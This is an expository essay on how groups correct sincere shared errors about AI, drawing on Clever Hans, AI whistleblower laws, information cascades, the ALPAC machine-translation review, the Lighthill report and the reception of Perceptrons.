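# How institutions correct shared sincere errors about AI capability and risk

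## What a shared sincere error is and why no whistleblower can reveal it

A shared sincere error is a false belief that most members of a group hold honestly, with nobody hiding evidence against it. Scientific fields, companies, professions and markets have all made such errors about artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s, sometimes overestimating its capabilities or dangers and sometimes underestimating them. Many of the institutions that exist to catch mistakes rely on people disclosing what they know. They can do little about a shared sincere error, because nobody in the group knows the belief is false. The group needs a correction mechanism, which is any process that makes a group revise a false belief, whether or not anyone designed it for that purpose.

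One of the best-documented examples predates computers, and concerns a horse.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 German newspapers argued for months about a Berlin horse named Hans that could apparently do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, had taught him much as one would teach a small child, with wooden pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof, and seemed able to add, read, spell, tell the date and pick the wrong note out of a chord. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst recorded the affair in detail in *Clever Hans* (1911), which has an introduction by Carl Stumpf, director of the Psychological Institute of the University of Berlin.

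The obvious suspicion was fraud, but it weakened when Hans also answered strangers while von Osten was out of sight. One of these strangers, a zoologist named Schillings, arrived in July as a sceptic, got correct answers himself, and was soon bringing new guests every day.

In September thirteen men met to settle whether trickery was involved. They included a circus manager, the director of the zoo, a veterinarian, a physiologist and Stumpf. One man watched von Osten's head, another his eyes, another his right hand, while the circus manager watched the whole. Nobody saw a signal. On 12 September they signed a statement that ruled out intentional signs and any familiar kind of unintentional sign, and recommended further investigation. They took no position on whether Hans could think. Many readers nevertheless took the statement as confirmation that he could, so the commission's failure to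 find a cheat strengthened the false belief.

It had also come close to the right test. Five times, Schillings gave the horse a number and left, and then von Osten, who did not know the number, came back and asked for a calculation with it. Hans mostly just tapped the number again. The commission had an excuse to hand, since Schillings had mistakenly told the horse in the first two trials to repeat the number. (Von Osten had supplied another in advance: Hans would realise that his master did not know the number, and might feel like playing a prank.)

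Stumpf, Pfungst and a colleague named von Hornbostel stopped looking for a cheat. From 13 October to 29 November, they gave Hans the same kinds of problem, sometimes when the questioner knew the answer and sometimes when nobody present did. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man could work out the total.

| Task | Right when the questioner did not know | Right when the questioner knew |
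|---|---|---|
| Tap the number on a card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Find a written word in a row | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Count balls on a frame | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Across all the tapping tests, Pfungst put the success rate at 90 to 100% when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10%, which he attributed to chance, when the questioner didn't. Hans, the horse, did somewhat better on calendar questions, getting 4 of 14 right when the questioner didn't know the answers, because the keeper was standing nearby and happened to know those dates.

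Hans next wore large blinders. He was right in 6% of trials when he could not see the questioner and 89% when he could, so the help was visual. An earlier set of blinders had been too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. He got 72% of those trials right. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse could not see, and anyone who did the same would have concluded that Hans needed no signal.

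Pfungst then found the signal by watching von Osten. After posing a problem, a questioner leaned slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were doing this. Pfungst himself got correct answers from Hans before he was aware of giving any sign.

Von Osten believed that Hans heard the question even when a person only thought it, and he tested this by blocking the sound with ear-muffs and placards. Hans got 19 of the 20 questions wrong when the sound was supposedly blocked, and none of the 28 wrong when a path was left open. The data fitted the theory almost perfectly, but the theory was false. When Pfungst repeated the trials, Hans gave some correct answers with the sound blocked, and did equally well when Pfungst did not even think the question. Von Osten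 was sincere and his experiment looked controlled, but Pfungst concluded that von Osten's expectations had produced the results.

Stumpf reported on 9 December, less than three months after the commission. The correction was quick and right, but it did not convince everyone. Von Osten went on exhibiting Hans, and visitors who had learned from Schillings exactly which movements to look for came back and said they could see none.

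### Sincere error, concealment and private doubt

Nobody in that courtyard had anything to confess, which separates a shared sincere error from concealment. Concealment means knowing something relevant and keeping it from those who rely on you. The two can look identical from outside, since in both a group makes a false claim and defends it. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that every member answers an anonymous poll honestly. Somebody would report a concealed fact, but if the error were sincere, most members would probably repeat it.

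The same imaginary poll would also identify pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately doubt a claim but each thinks that the others believe it. Those doubts come out as soon as people can voice them safely, and the supposed consensus may collapse within a day. Scientists have unvoiced doubts too. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, a project in psychology, collected 13 written statements from researchers who had lost confidence in one of their own published findings, and a survey across disciplines found that such losses of confidence are common but rarely reach the public record. Pluralistic ignorance also requires a mistaken idea of what others think, so private doubt about one's own paper is not enough. But because a unanimous literature may leave out many private doubts, one should check for them before concluding that a whole field sincerely believes something.

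A motivated belief is one that a person's wishes or interests helped to produce. The term describes where a belief came from, whereas concealment and pluralistic ignorance both involve a gap between what people think and what they say. A motivated belief can therefore be perfectly sincere, as with von Osten, who had spent years on his horse and badly wanted to be right.

### What whistleblower laws protect

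A whistleblower is an insider who passes on information that outsiders lack, usually at some personal risk. Laws that protect whistleblowers reduce that risk, but they cannot give insiders information they don't have. The coverage of the two leading sets of rules for AI shows this limit fairly clearly.

In the United States the main example is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The enacted law bars these developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, for reporting to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or a superior or colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken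 the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

SB 53 protects employees who report a danger they have reasonable cause to believe in, even if no one has lied or committed a crime. It therefore protects an engineer who reports that everyone else on the team has honestly underestimated a model. But if everyone whose job is to assess a risk accepts the same mistaken estimate, none of them has reasonable cause to believe in the danger, and no one reports it. A regulator who receives no reports cannot tell whether the company is safe or all its assessors are mistaken.

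The danger ground also applies only to errors that understate danger, because a team that overrates its model's abilities or hazards has no hidden danger to disclose.

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A September 2025 analysis by a California State Assembly committee lists this exemption among the late changes to the bill, along with the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections. The exemption is defensible because few companies would volunteer a risk estimate if an honest mistake could cost them up to a million dollars. But almost by definition, the state cannot punish a sincere and reasonable error about catastrophic risk as a false statement.

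European law protects more people but covers a narrower kind of report. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* shows that the EU's AI Act takes its whistleblower protections from an older, general law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019). That directive covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, trainees, contractors' staff and people who have already left. Their reports must concern a breach, meaning an act or omission that is unlawful or defeats the purpose of the rules. Reasonable suspicions and information about attempts to conceal a breach also count, but the reporter must have had reasonable grounds to think the information true. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models report harmful practices or other violations anonymously. According to eucrim's *Commission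 Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the directive's protection against retaliation did not automatically extend to reports under the AI Act until 2 August 2026.

Where a rule requires an adequate risk assessment, an inadequate one might itself count as a breach, but somebody has to suspect that it is inadequate. If whistleblower protection laws had existed in Berlin in 1904, von Osten, Schillings and the keeper could have used them without fear, but all three would have reported that the horse could count because they believed it could.

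SB 53 also has provisions that depend less on dissenters. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's logic as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. This could in principle expose a sincere error, because it puts evidence in front of people who may not share the company's assumptions. But the reports that SB 53 makes large developers publish need contain only summaries of their risk assessments, and a summary by people who share a mistake will usually repeat it. Pfungst had to test von Osten's horse himself, because a summary of von Osten's results would not have revealed the error.

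### Why many honest experts can be wrong together

If a hundred competent people estimate something independently, some will guess too high and others too low, so their errors mostly cancel. If their estimates aren't independent, they can all err in the same direction, and adding more people may not correct the error.

Suppose that n experts each estimate some quantity, for instance the year in which AI will reach a given milestone. Each estimate has an error with standard deviation s, and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of s² each and n(n − 1) covariances of rs² each, so

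variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

If 100 experts have s = 10 years and r = 0, the variance of their average is 100 × 0.01 = 1, and the average is typically off by about 1.0 year. If r = 0.5, the variance is 100 × (0.5 + 0.005) = 50.5, and the typical error is about 7.1 years. That is about as precise as the average of two independent experts. Recruiting more experts hardly helps, because only the second term, 0.005, shrinks as n grows. With r = 0.5, the average of a million experts would still typically be off by about 7.1 years.

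Worse, the group looks much more reliable than it is. An outsider sees how far the experts differ from one another, but those differences don't include the error they share. With r = 0.5, the estimates have a standard deviation of about 7.1 years around their own average. An observer who assumed the experts' errors were independent would divide that by the square root of 100 and report an uncertainty of 0.7 years, a tenth of the true figure.

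Correlated errors are errors that point the same way because people share data, methods or assumptions. The thirteen men of the Hans commission all relied on the same assumption about what eyes could detect. Stumpf admitted afterwards that he could not believe a horse would perceive movements that escaped the circus manager. Ten more observers with the same assumption would have signed the same conclusion without making it more reliable.

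The formula takes the correlation as given. Correlation can also arise among people who start with independent evidence if they watch one another's conclusions. Economists call the result an information cascade. In a simple model of one, there are two possible answers, equally likely at the start. Each person receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. People choose publicly, one after another, seeing the earlier choices but not the signals behind them.

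The first person follows their own signal. The second does too if it agrees with the first person's choice. If it conflicts, the evidence is evenly balanced and the second person is indifferent; suppose that people in this position follow their own signal. If the first two people choose the same answer, the third can infer that both their signals favoured it. Even if the third person's own signal points the other way, the evidence still favours that answer by one signal, so it is sensible to choose it too. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from the third person's choice and faces the same situation, as does everyone after that.

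If the first two people disagree, their evidence cancels and the process starts again with the next two. Both people in a pair are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and they split with probability 0.42. Since a split restarts the process, the group settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. If a hundred people had pooled their signals and gone with the majority, the chance of a wrong answer would have been below one in ten thousand.

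Everyone in a wrong cascade is honest and reasoning correctly. Roughly 70% of the people who join it hold a signal against it, but they have weighed that signal and concluded that it is probably noise. This differs from pluralistic ignorance, in which people hide their doubts. Polling cascade members on their raw evidence would therefore overturn the error, even though an anonymous poll of their opinions would confirm it.

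However many people have joined, the cascade rests on a lead of only two signals, which makes the majority answer about 84% likely. A single public test that contradicts the majority therefore outweighs the entire crowd if the test is right more than about 84% of the time. A shared faulty instrument is harder to deal with, since repeated readings from it only confirm the mistake. Real communities are more complicated than either model, partly because it matters a great deal who sees whose results. The support for Hans probably came from both a cascade and a shared faulty instrument. Some scientists sided with Schillings once he had put his reputation behind the horse, while others had watched Hans for themselves, with questioners who all leaned forward.

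### Do incentives leave room for sincerity?

Someone who has watched AI companies raise money may find this account too charitable. A firm whose value depends on what its models can do has a reason to exaggerate their abilities and play down their dangers, and its employees may own shares. On this view, purely sincere errors are rare in commercial AI. Most apparent examples are salesmanship that makes a few employees uneasy, and protecting those employees is the right remedy after all.

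The premise about incentives is surely correct, but an incentive can bias what people believe without making anyone lie. A laboratory's tests might err equally often in both directions, while its staff re-examine every disappointing result and accept the pleasing ones after a glance. They would fix the errors that made their system look worse but leave the ones that made it look better. They would believe every number they published, yet the results as a whole would make the system look better than it is. Hiring can have the same effect if people who doubt a company's central idea tend not to apply.

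Jason Hu's *When Errors Become Consensus* (2026) describes how the nineteenth-century chemist Justus von Liebig taught that protein fuels muscles and, in 1865, launched a meat extract based on that idea. That same year, Adolf Fick and Johannes Wislicenus climbed a mountain in the Swiss Alps on a protein-free diet, measured the nitrogen they excreted, and found that fats and carbohydrates had supplied the energy. Later studies found that the extract contained hardly any protein. Liebig never rigorously tested his claim and attacked those who challenged it, while the extract kept selling. Hu largely agreed with a reader who suggested that the belief had lasted because it was profitable, but in the same discussion judged Liebig "wrong rather than dishonest".

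That verdict is an opinion about a dead man's state of mind, and Liebig's aggression towards critics could support a harsher one. Lying is a much less plausible explanation for the enthusiasm of the doctors and of Florence Nightingale, who also endorsed the extract. The claim began with a commercial motive, but by the time it reached them it had become an ordinary honest belief.

The objection does show that sincerity comes in degrees. Someone who suspects that a certain test would go badly, and so never runs it, falls between an honest believer and a liar. There is no damning result to leak, but a colleague who notices the missing test can report it. Whistleblower protection is therefore worth having even in a mostly sincere company, but it cannot remove the bias that a shared incentive creates in everyone's honest judgment. Averaging people's estimates does not remove that bias either,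 because if a hundred estimates are each two years too optimistic, their average is also two years too optimistic.

### How a group can find out

Pfungst tested the horse in conditions where a horse that could count would behave differently from one that was reading its questioner, so he could find the error without anyone admitting to it. The main mechanisms for correcting errors about AI also work without a confession, though several are much less tidy.

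- In replication, researchers repeat or re-analyse a study to see whether its result holds.
- Anomalies, results that the accepted view cannot easily explain, may pile up until people look for another view, as the historian Thomas Kuhn described.
- A randomized controlled trial assigns cases to treatment or comparison by chance, so that what people expect from a tool can be set against what happens when they use it.
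- An audit of the measuring instrument examines the benchmark itself, the fixed set of tasks and scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems, for instance for wrong answers in the key or for contamination, the presence of the tasks or answers in a model's training data.
- Scored forecasts are dated predictions with stated probabilities, which someone later compares with what happened.
- Market prices move when investors stake money against the prevailing view.
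- Accidents confront a group with harm that it had thought unlikely or impossible.
- Outside inspection lets people whom a company does not employ examine its internal evidence.

Any of these can also push a group too far. A field that discovers it has been too hopeful may become too gloomy, and hold the new belief just as sincerely. Such an overcorrection needs its own correction mechanism.

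## Machine translation and the review of 1966

American research on machine translation, the translation of text by computer, went through a decade of excessive hope followed by what many consider an overcorrection. Hope rose sharply after a demonstration in 1954. It ended in 1966, when a committee set up at the funders' request reported that human translators could already give the government better translations, sooner and for less money.

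### The demonstration of 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed English translations almost at once. One of them read "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The *New York Times* put the story on its front page. Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, who led the project with IBM's Cuthbert Hurd, predicted that computers might be translating several languages in important fields in five years, or perhaps three. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported his estimate that translating scientific and technical literature in general might require as many as a hundred rules.

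The 1954 Georgetown-IBM demonstration used six rules. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reconstructs how they worked. The dictionary held 250 items, counting stems and endings separately, with at most two English equivalents for each. The stem *ugl-* was listed as both "coal" and "angle", and the program chose between them by the ending, *-a* for "angle" and *-ya* for "coal". Another rule swapped neighbouring words, so that *gyeneral mayor* came out as "major general". No rule used anything beyond the adjacent items, and the program did not identify nouns, verbs or clauses.

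The team chose sentences that such rules could handle. Most of the sixty or so were about chemistry and followed a few fixed patterns, such as "They obtain iron out of ore" and "Copper is obtained out of ore". The set contained no negative sentences, questions or subordinate clauses. The journalists preferred a more varied group of about twenty sentences on law, war and politics, for which the team had written special dictionary entries and codes.

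### Why it misled honest people

Hutchins judges that the rules really did generate the chemistry sentences in the demonstration, and every newspaper report mentioned its small scale. Dostert had gone to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and come back an enthusiast. He certainly wanted research money, but a year after the demonstration he was still arguing in print that it had shown that human editing was unnecessary. His belief appears to have been both motivated and sincere.

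People misjudged how the task would change as it grew. The small dictionary helped make the output readable because it listed only one English word for most Russian words, so the program could seldom choose the wrong one. A larger dictionary adds alternatives, and the errors multiply. If a program picks the right meaning of an ambiguous word 90% of the time, it will get a sentence with six such words right only about 53% of the time.

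Ten years later the government's reviewers printed some of the 1954 sentences beside the output of four newer systems on an ordinary Russian article about space biology. The 1954 sentences were far easier to read. One of the newer systems, essentially Georgetown's own, translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets".

Rival researchers disliked the publicity in 1954 and suspected trickery, but many of them came to share the hope. Bar-Hillel (1960) wrote in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* that they had quickly solved many problems and felt that a working system was close, but the problems they had solved were the easy ones.

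Governments also seem to have encouraged each other. The Soviet Union began large-scale work in 1955, probably because of the New York demonstration, and Soviet interest then helped Georgetown to win its first American grant in June 1956. This resembles an information cascade, with each government taking the other's interest as evidence when both had started from the same sixty sentences. (Within months of getting the money, the Georgetown group abandoned the 1954 method.)

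### The box in the pen

In 1952, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. Even before the demonstration, he thought that fully automatic, highly accurate translation was out of the question in the near future, and that it would take either trillions of bits of storage or programs that could learn (Bar-Hillel, 1953).

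Bar-Hillel's best-known argument is in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In its example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it, and the text then says, "The box was in the pen." If "pen" can mean only a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, every competent reader picks the enclosure at once, because toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. The passage doesn't mention these relative sizes, and no translation program contained that information.

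Most researchers expected context to settle such cases. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a computer could determine a word's meaning by examining enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they also use what they already know. A program that only checked for the word "inkstand" would interpret "pen" as a writing instrument in both "The pen was in the inkstand", where that is correct, and "The inkstand was in the pen", where it is wrong.

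Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that the machine could be given the missing knowledge. He called this "utterly chimerical" because it would require a universal encyclopedia, and even that would not be enough. Anyone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a computer do the same.

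Bar-Hillel's argument was sound for the programs of 1960 and their likely successors. But he also said that no "imaginable" program could resolve the sentence's ambiguity, which was a claim about what he and his colleagues could imagine.

Bar-Hillel had already put his criticisms to a funder in *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959), written for the US Office of Naval Research. Funding continued, with nearly three quarters of the National Science Foundation's spending on machine translation up to 1965 going out in grants dated 1961 or later. The Air Force spent more on it in fiscal year 1964 than in any other year. Bar-Hillel (1962) still described the doubters as a small minority, though apparently a growing one.

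One reason is probably that the argument proved that errors would occur, but not how many. Bar-Hillel admitted that he did not know how often such sentences appeared, and that some scientific articles might contain none. An agency could accept the whole argument and still fund the work if it wanted only rough translations, or drafts for human editors, which Bar-Hillel himself recommended. To decide whether any of this was worth the money, the agencies needed figures for quality and cost, which the argument did not provide.

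Bar-Hillel said that to test the strongest claims, outsiders should choose the text or the researchers should publish the whole program. One Georgetown team claimed full automation and high quality but had neither let outsiders choose the text nor published its whole program. At its demonstration, the computer mostly translated text that the team had prepared in advance, and the output was sometimes ungrammatical for a text that was less thoroughly prepared.

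### How the committee compared machines with people

In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation, acting also for the Department of Defense and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Two of its members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with its progress. Oettinger (1963) had already agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique, so the argument eventually reached the funders through him. The committee heard from active researchers, but none of them were members.

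In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC noted that the agencies had mostly been paying for a practical benefit, so the committee asked whether they needed machines at all. It found no shortage of translators. The government's Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Scientists could also learn to read Russian in their own subject in 200 hours or less.

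To measure translation quality, the psychologist John Carroll drew 144 sentences at random from four passages of a Russian book. He had 36 people rate three human and three machine translations on a nine-point scale of intelligibility, without telling them which was which. Among the 18 raters who knew no Russian, the human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations averaged 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. Unlike in the 1954 demonstration, the builders of the systems could not pick the sentences, because Carroll drew them at random.

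A separate reading test used unedited output from the Air Force's system. In physics, its readers were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human editing narrowed the gaps to 3%, 11% and 13%, but it also slowed the process. The Air Force took 109 days on average to complete an edited machine translation, mostly because of queues, editing and production, while the Joint Publications Research Service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

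ALPAC then estimated what an agency would pay to have 11 million words of Russian translated in a year, and warned that its cost data were incomplete.

| Method | Quality | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Translators on the staff | Good | $440,000 |
| Outside contractors | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
| Machine translation with human editing | Fair | $400,000 |
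| Unedited machine translation | Unsatisfactory | over $80,000 |
| Translators with computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |

Unedited output was much the cheapest, so the committee worked out what it would cost in readers' time. The saving per 1,000 Russian words was

saving = H − M − W × N × (t₂ − t₁),

where H is the price of human translation ($21.60), M that of machine output ($7.63), W the cost of an hour of a reader's time ($10), N the number of readers, and t₂ and t₁ the hours needed to read the machine and human versions (0.16 and 0.08). The saving is therefore $13.97 minus 80 cents per reader, and it disappears at the eighteenth reader. One agency routinely made 175 copies of most of its translations. If someone read every copy, the machine version would lose about $126 per 1,000 words.

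This calculation depends heavily on Carroll's finding that machine output takes twice as long to read. With the 21% slowdown from the other test, the break-even point would move to between 65 and 85 readers. Human translation would still be cheaper for 175 readers, but by much less.

The committee took machine translation to mean useful output without human editing. In that sense, it concluded, "there has been no machine translation of general scientific text", and none was in immediate prospect. It recommended that the government support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science and not judge it by its usefulness to translators. It also wanted practical work on measuring quality, cutting delays and giving translators better tools. At a German military agency, for instance, translators without a computer-made glossary of the technical terms in their text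 had taken 66% longer on average than those with one.

The correction came nearly thirteen years after the demonstration and more than seven after Bar-Hillel's report to the Navy.

### Was it an overcorrection?

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, criticizes the committee but agrees with its central finding that the translations were poor and did not appear to justify the money. Many readers went further and concluded that machine translation was hopeless, and for years afterwards researchers found an interest in it "almost shameful". The committee had written that sudden success was very unlikely, but also that it was wise to "press forward undaunted, in the name of science".

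The Academy recognized before publication that the report, read in isolation, might end support for computational linguistics too. A covering letter of July 1966 mentions this fear and passes on Pierce's recommendation of $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics research. By the committee's count, the government had been spending less than that on machine translation, an average of about $2 million a year.

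According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years. The decline had already begun before the report. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan closed in 1962, and Georgetown received no funding after 1963. Some work continued after 1966. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, named Texas, Georgetown and the CIA among the few institutions that still had projects, and Wayne State University carried on until 1972. The Air Force also paid for a second assessment. Lehmann and Stachowitz (1971) consulted 20 experts for this *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* and recommended more research, on the grounds that good translations were achievable in the near future. The two men ran the Texas project, so they had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

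Hutchins faults the committee for comparing hand-picked sentences from 1954 with general-purpose systems working on unprepared text, two of them still experimental. That seems a little unfair, since the committee called the early samples "deceptively encouraging". His other main complaint is stronger. The committee considered only the US government's need for translations from Russian and ignored commerce and other languages, where Europe and Japan kept making progress. It answered its funders' question well, but the answer could not show whether the technology was worth developing for anyone else. So there was an overcorrection. The committee's narrow remit contributed to it, but most of it came from readers who applied the committee's judgment of existing systems to the whole field.

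Whether it delayed success is harder to say. Rule-based systems later proved useful where the text covered a narrow subject, as with Canadian weather bulletins, or where rough output was good enough. Around 1990, researchers at IBM began to use statistics from millions of human-translated sentences to produce translations, and in the 2010s neural networks trained on such text greatly improved quality. Those methods needed computing power and digital text that nobody had in 1966. Large language models can now tell which kind of pen Bar-Hillel's sentence means, although nobody compiled by hand the encyclopedia he thought a machine would need. He was right that high-quality translation would require machines that learn, but he doubted that gathering statistics about language would help much.

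### Lighthill's review of British AI

Britain's Science Research Council commissioned a review of AI as a whole and published it in 1973. The only reviewer was James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, who ran no experiments. His central argument was that programs that did well on toy problems would fail on realistic ones because of combinatorial explosion, the multiplication of possibilities as a problem grows. If a program has ten options at every step, a five-step problem has 100,000 possible sequences and a twenty-step problem has 10²⁰. Lighthill also cited ALPAC's verdict on machine translation as evidence of AI's disappointments, so the two reviews were not independent.

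The Council printed replies alongside the report, including one from Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh. In a later review, the American computer scientist John McCarthy objected that AI researchers had known about combinatorial explosion from the start and had been working on ways around it. This was a good reply, because the explosion defeats a program that tries every possibility but doesn't show how much of the search a better program could skip. ALPAC had measured particular systems against particular alternatives, so a critic could check its calculations. Lighthill's argument offered no similar way to find out which problems would stay out of reach, or for how long. British support for AI still shrank, and it did not recover until the 1980s. Neural network research had begun to decline a few years earlier, in 1969.

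## Neural networks from Perceptrons to ImageNet

Neural networks are webs of simple artificial neurons that learn from examples. Machine translation researchers had begun by expecting too much, but the larger error about neural networks was to expect too little. From about 1969, most AI researchers believed that these networks had little future. A revival in the late 1980s persuaded some of them, but most computer vision researchers remained unconvinced until 2012. Nobody was hiding anything, and *Perceptrons*, the book that had spread the belief, also contained the best reason to doubt it.

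### Rosenblatt's perceptron

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and his funder, the US Office of Naval Research, presented the perceptron to the press in Washington. An IBM computer simulating the machine correctly identified whether a square was on the left or right of a field in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk and be conscious of their existence. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran points out in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) that the machine could not have told those squares from triangles of about the same size. It compared images by how much they overlapped and took no account of shape.

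The hardware version, the Mark 1, had 400 inputs arranged as a 20 × 20 "retina", 512 association units that each looked at up to 40 of those inputs, and 8 output units. Only the connections to the output units could change, which is why people call it a single-layer network. An output unit multiplied each incoming signal x by a weight w, added up the results, and switched on if the total exceeded a threshold θ:

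output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ, and 0 otherwise.

During training, Rosenblatt's perceptron adjusted its weights whenever it gave a wrong answer. Rosenblatt claimed that this would eventually produce correct weights for any task that had them. Marvin Minsky, who had gone to school with Rosenblatt and had given up his own work on neural networks, did not believe it at first. After the claim was proved mathematically, Minsky began to wonder which tasks had no correct weights.

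### The four cases of exclusive-or

The simplest such task is exclusive-or, in which the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each of the four input combinations puts a condition on the weights.

| Inputs | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than θ. But the last condition requires w₁ + w₂ to be at most θ. No weights can meet all four conditions, so more training would not help.

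Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The hidden unit has weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5, and it receives the two inputs with weights of 1 and the hidden unit's signal with a weight of −2. If neither input is on, the total is 0 and the output stays off. If one is on, the total is 1 and the output switches on. If both are on, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and the output stays off.

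Researchers knew by 1961 that hidden units could overcome such problems, but they had no good way to train them. When an output is wrong, the trainer knows what it should have been, but not what each hidden unit should have done. The units were also all-or-nothing, so a small change to a weight usually had no effect on the answer and didn't show which way to adjust the weight.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

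In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) asked how much of an image any one association unit needs as input. They defined the "order" of a perceptron as the largest number of points that any of its units takes as input. A low-order perceptron could reach its decision by adding up small, local pieces of evidence, which was much of the machine's appeal.

Some tasks, such as recognizing convex figures, turned out to be easier than they looked. A figure fails to be convex only if it contains two points with a gap on the line between them, so units that each check three points are enough. By contrast, parity, whether the number of black points is odd or even, needs at least one unit that covers the entire image. For connectedness, whether a figure is all in one piece, the number of points a single unit must check grows without limit as the image gets larger.

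Their simplest proof about connectedness applies to perceptrons whose units each cover only a small circle, and it has the same structure as the exclusive-or problem. It uses a long figure in two pieces. Altering either end alone joins the pieces, but altering both leaves two pieces. For the perceptron to classify the first two cases correctly, each alteration must raise the total above the threshold. No unit covers both ends, so altering both raises the total by the sum of the two amounts, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

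Minsky and Papert also showed that as the image grew, the weights a task required could become extremely large and the training extremely slow. They saw no value in experiments with small models that ignored what would happen at larger scale, a criticism that also applied to the 1954 translation demonstration. Perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with such machines by then. Minsky and Papert wrote that the results were generally disappointing, and that making the machines larger or running them longer seldom helped much.

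Minsky and Papert had no comparable theorem about networks with several trainable layers. They offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", in a passage that Olazaran examines closely. They said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem, and that somebody might yet discover a powerful theorem about training such networks.

### How a guess became a verdict

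Many readers did not distinguish the theorems from the guess, and concluded that mathematics had ruled out neural networks in general. Papert complained in 1988 that the field had used the book as proof that neural nets were "universally bad", although more than half of it was about what perceptrons could do. Minsky said in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons, and that "our book put a stop to those".

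Some researchers saw the mistake at once. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, wrote in a 1970 review that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the final structure. He added that people are also bad at judging parity and connectedness. For example, nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. Bernard Widrow of Stanford thought the theorems were irrelevant to the more complicated networks he had been building.

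But the people best placed to reply to *Perceptrons* had mostly left the field. Widrow had moved on to antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for neural networks in 1966 and switched to robotics. Rosenblatt carried on, but the Office of Naval Research had only $40,000 to $50,000 for such projects. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency could spend millions, and it had chosen symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. The book completed a decline in neural network research that was already serious by 1966.

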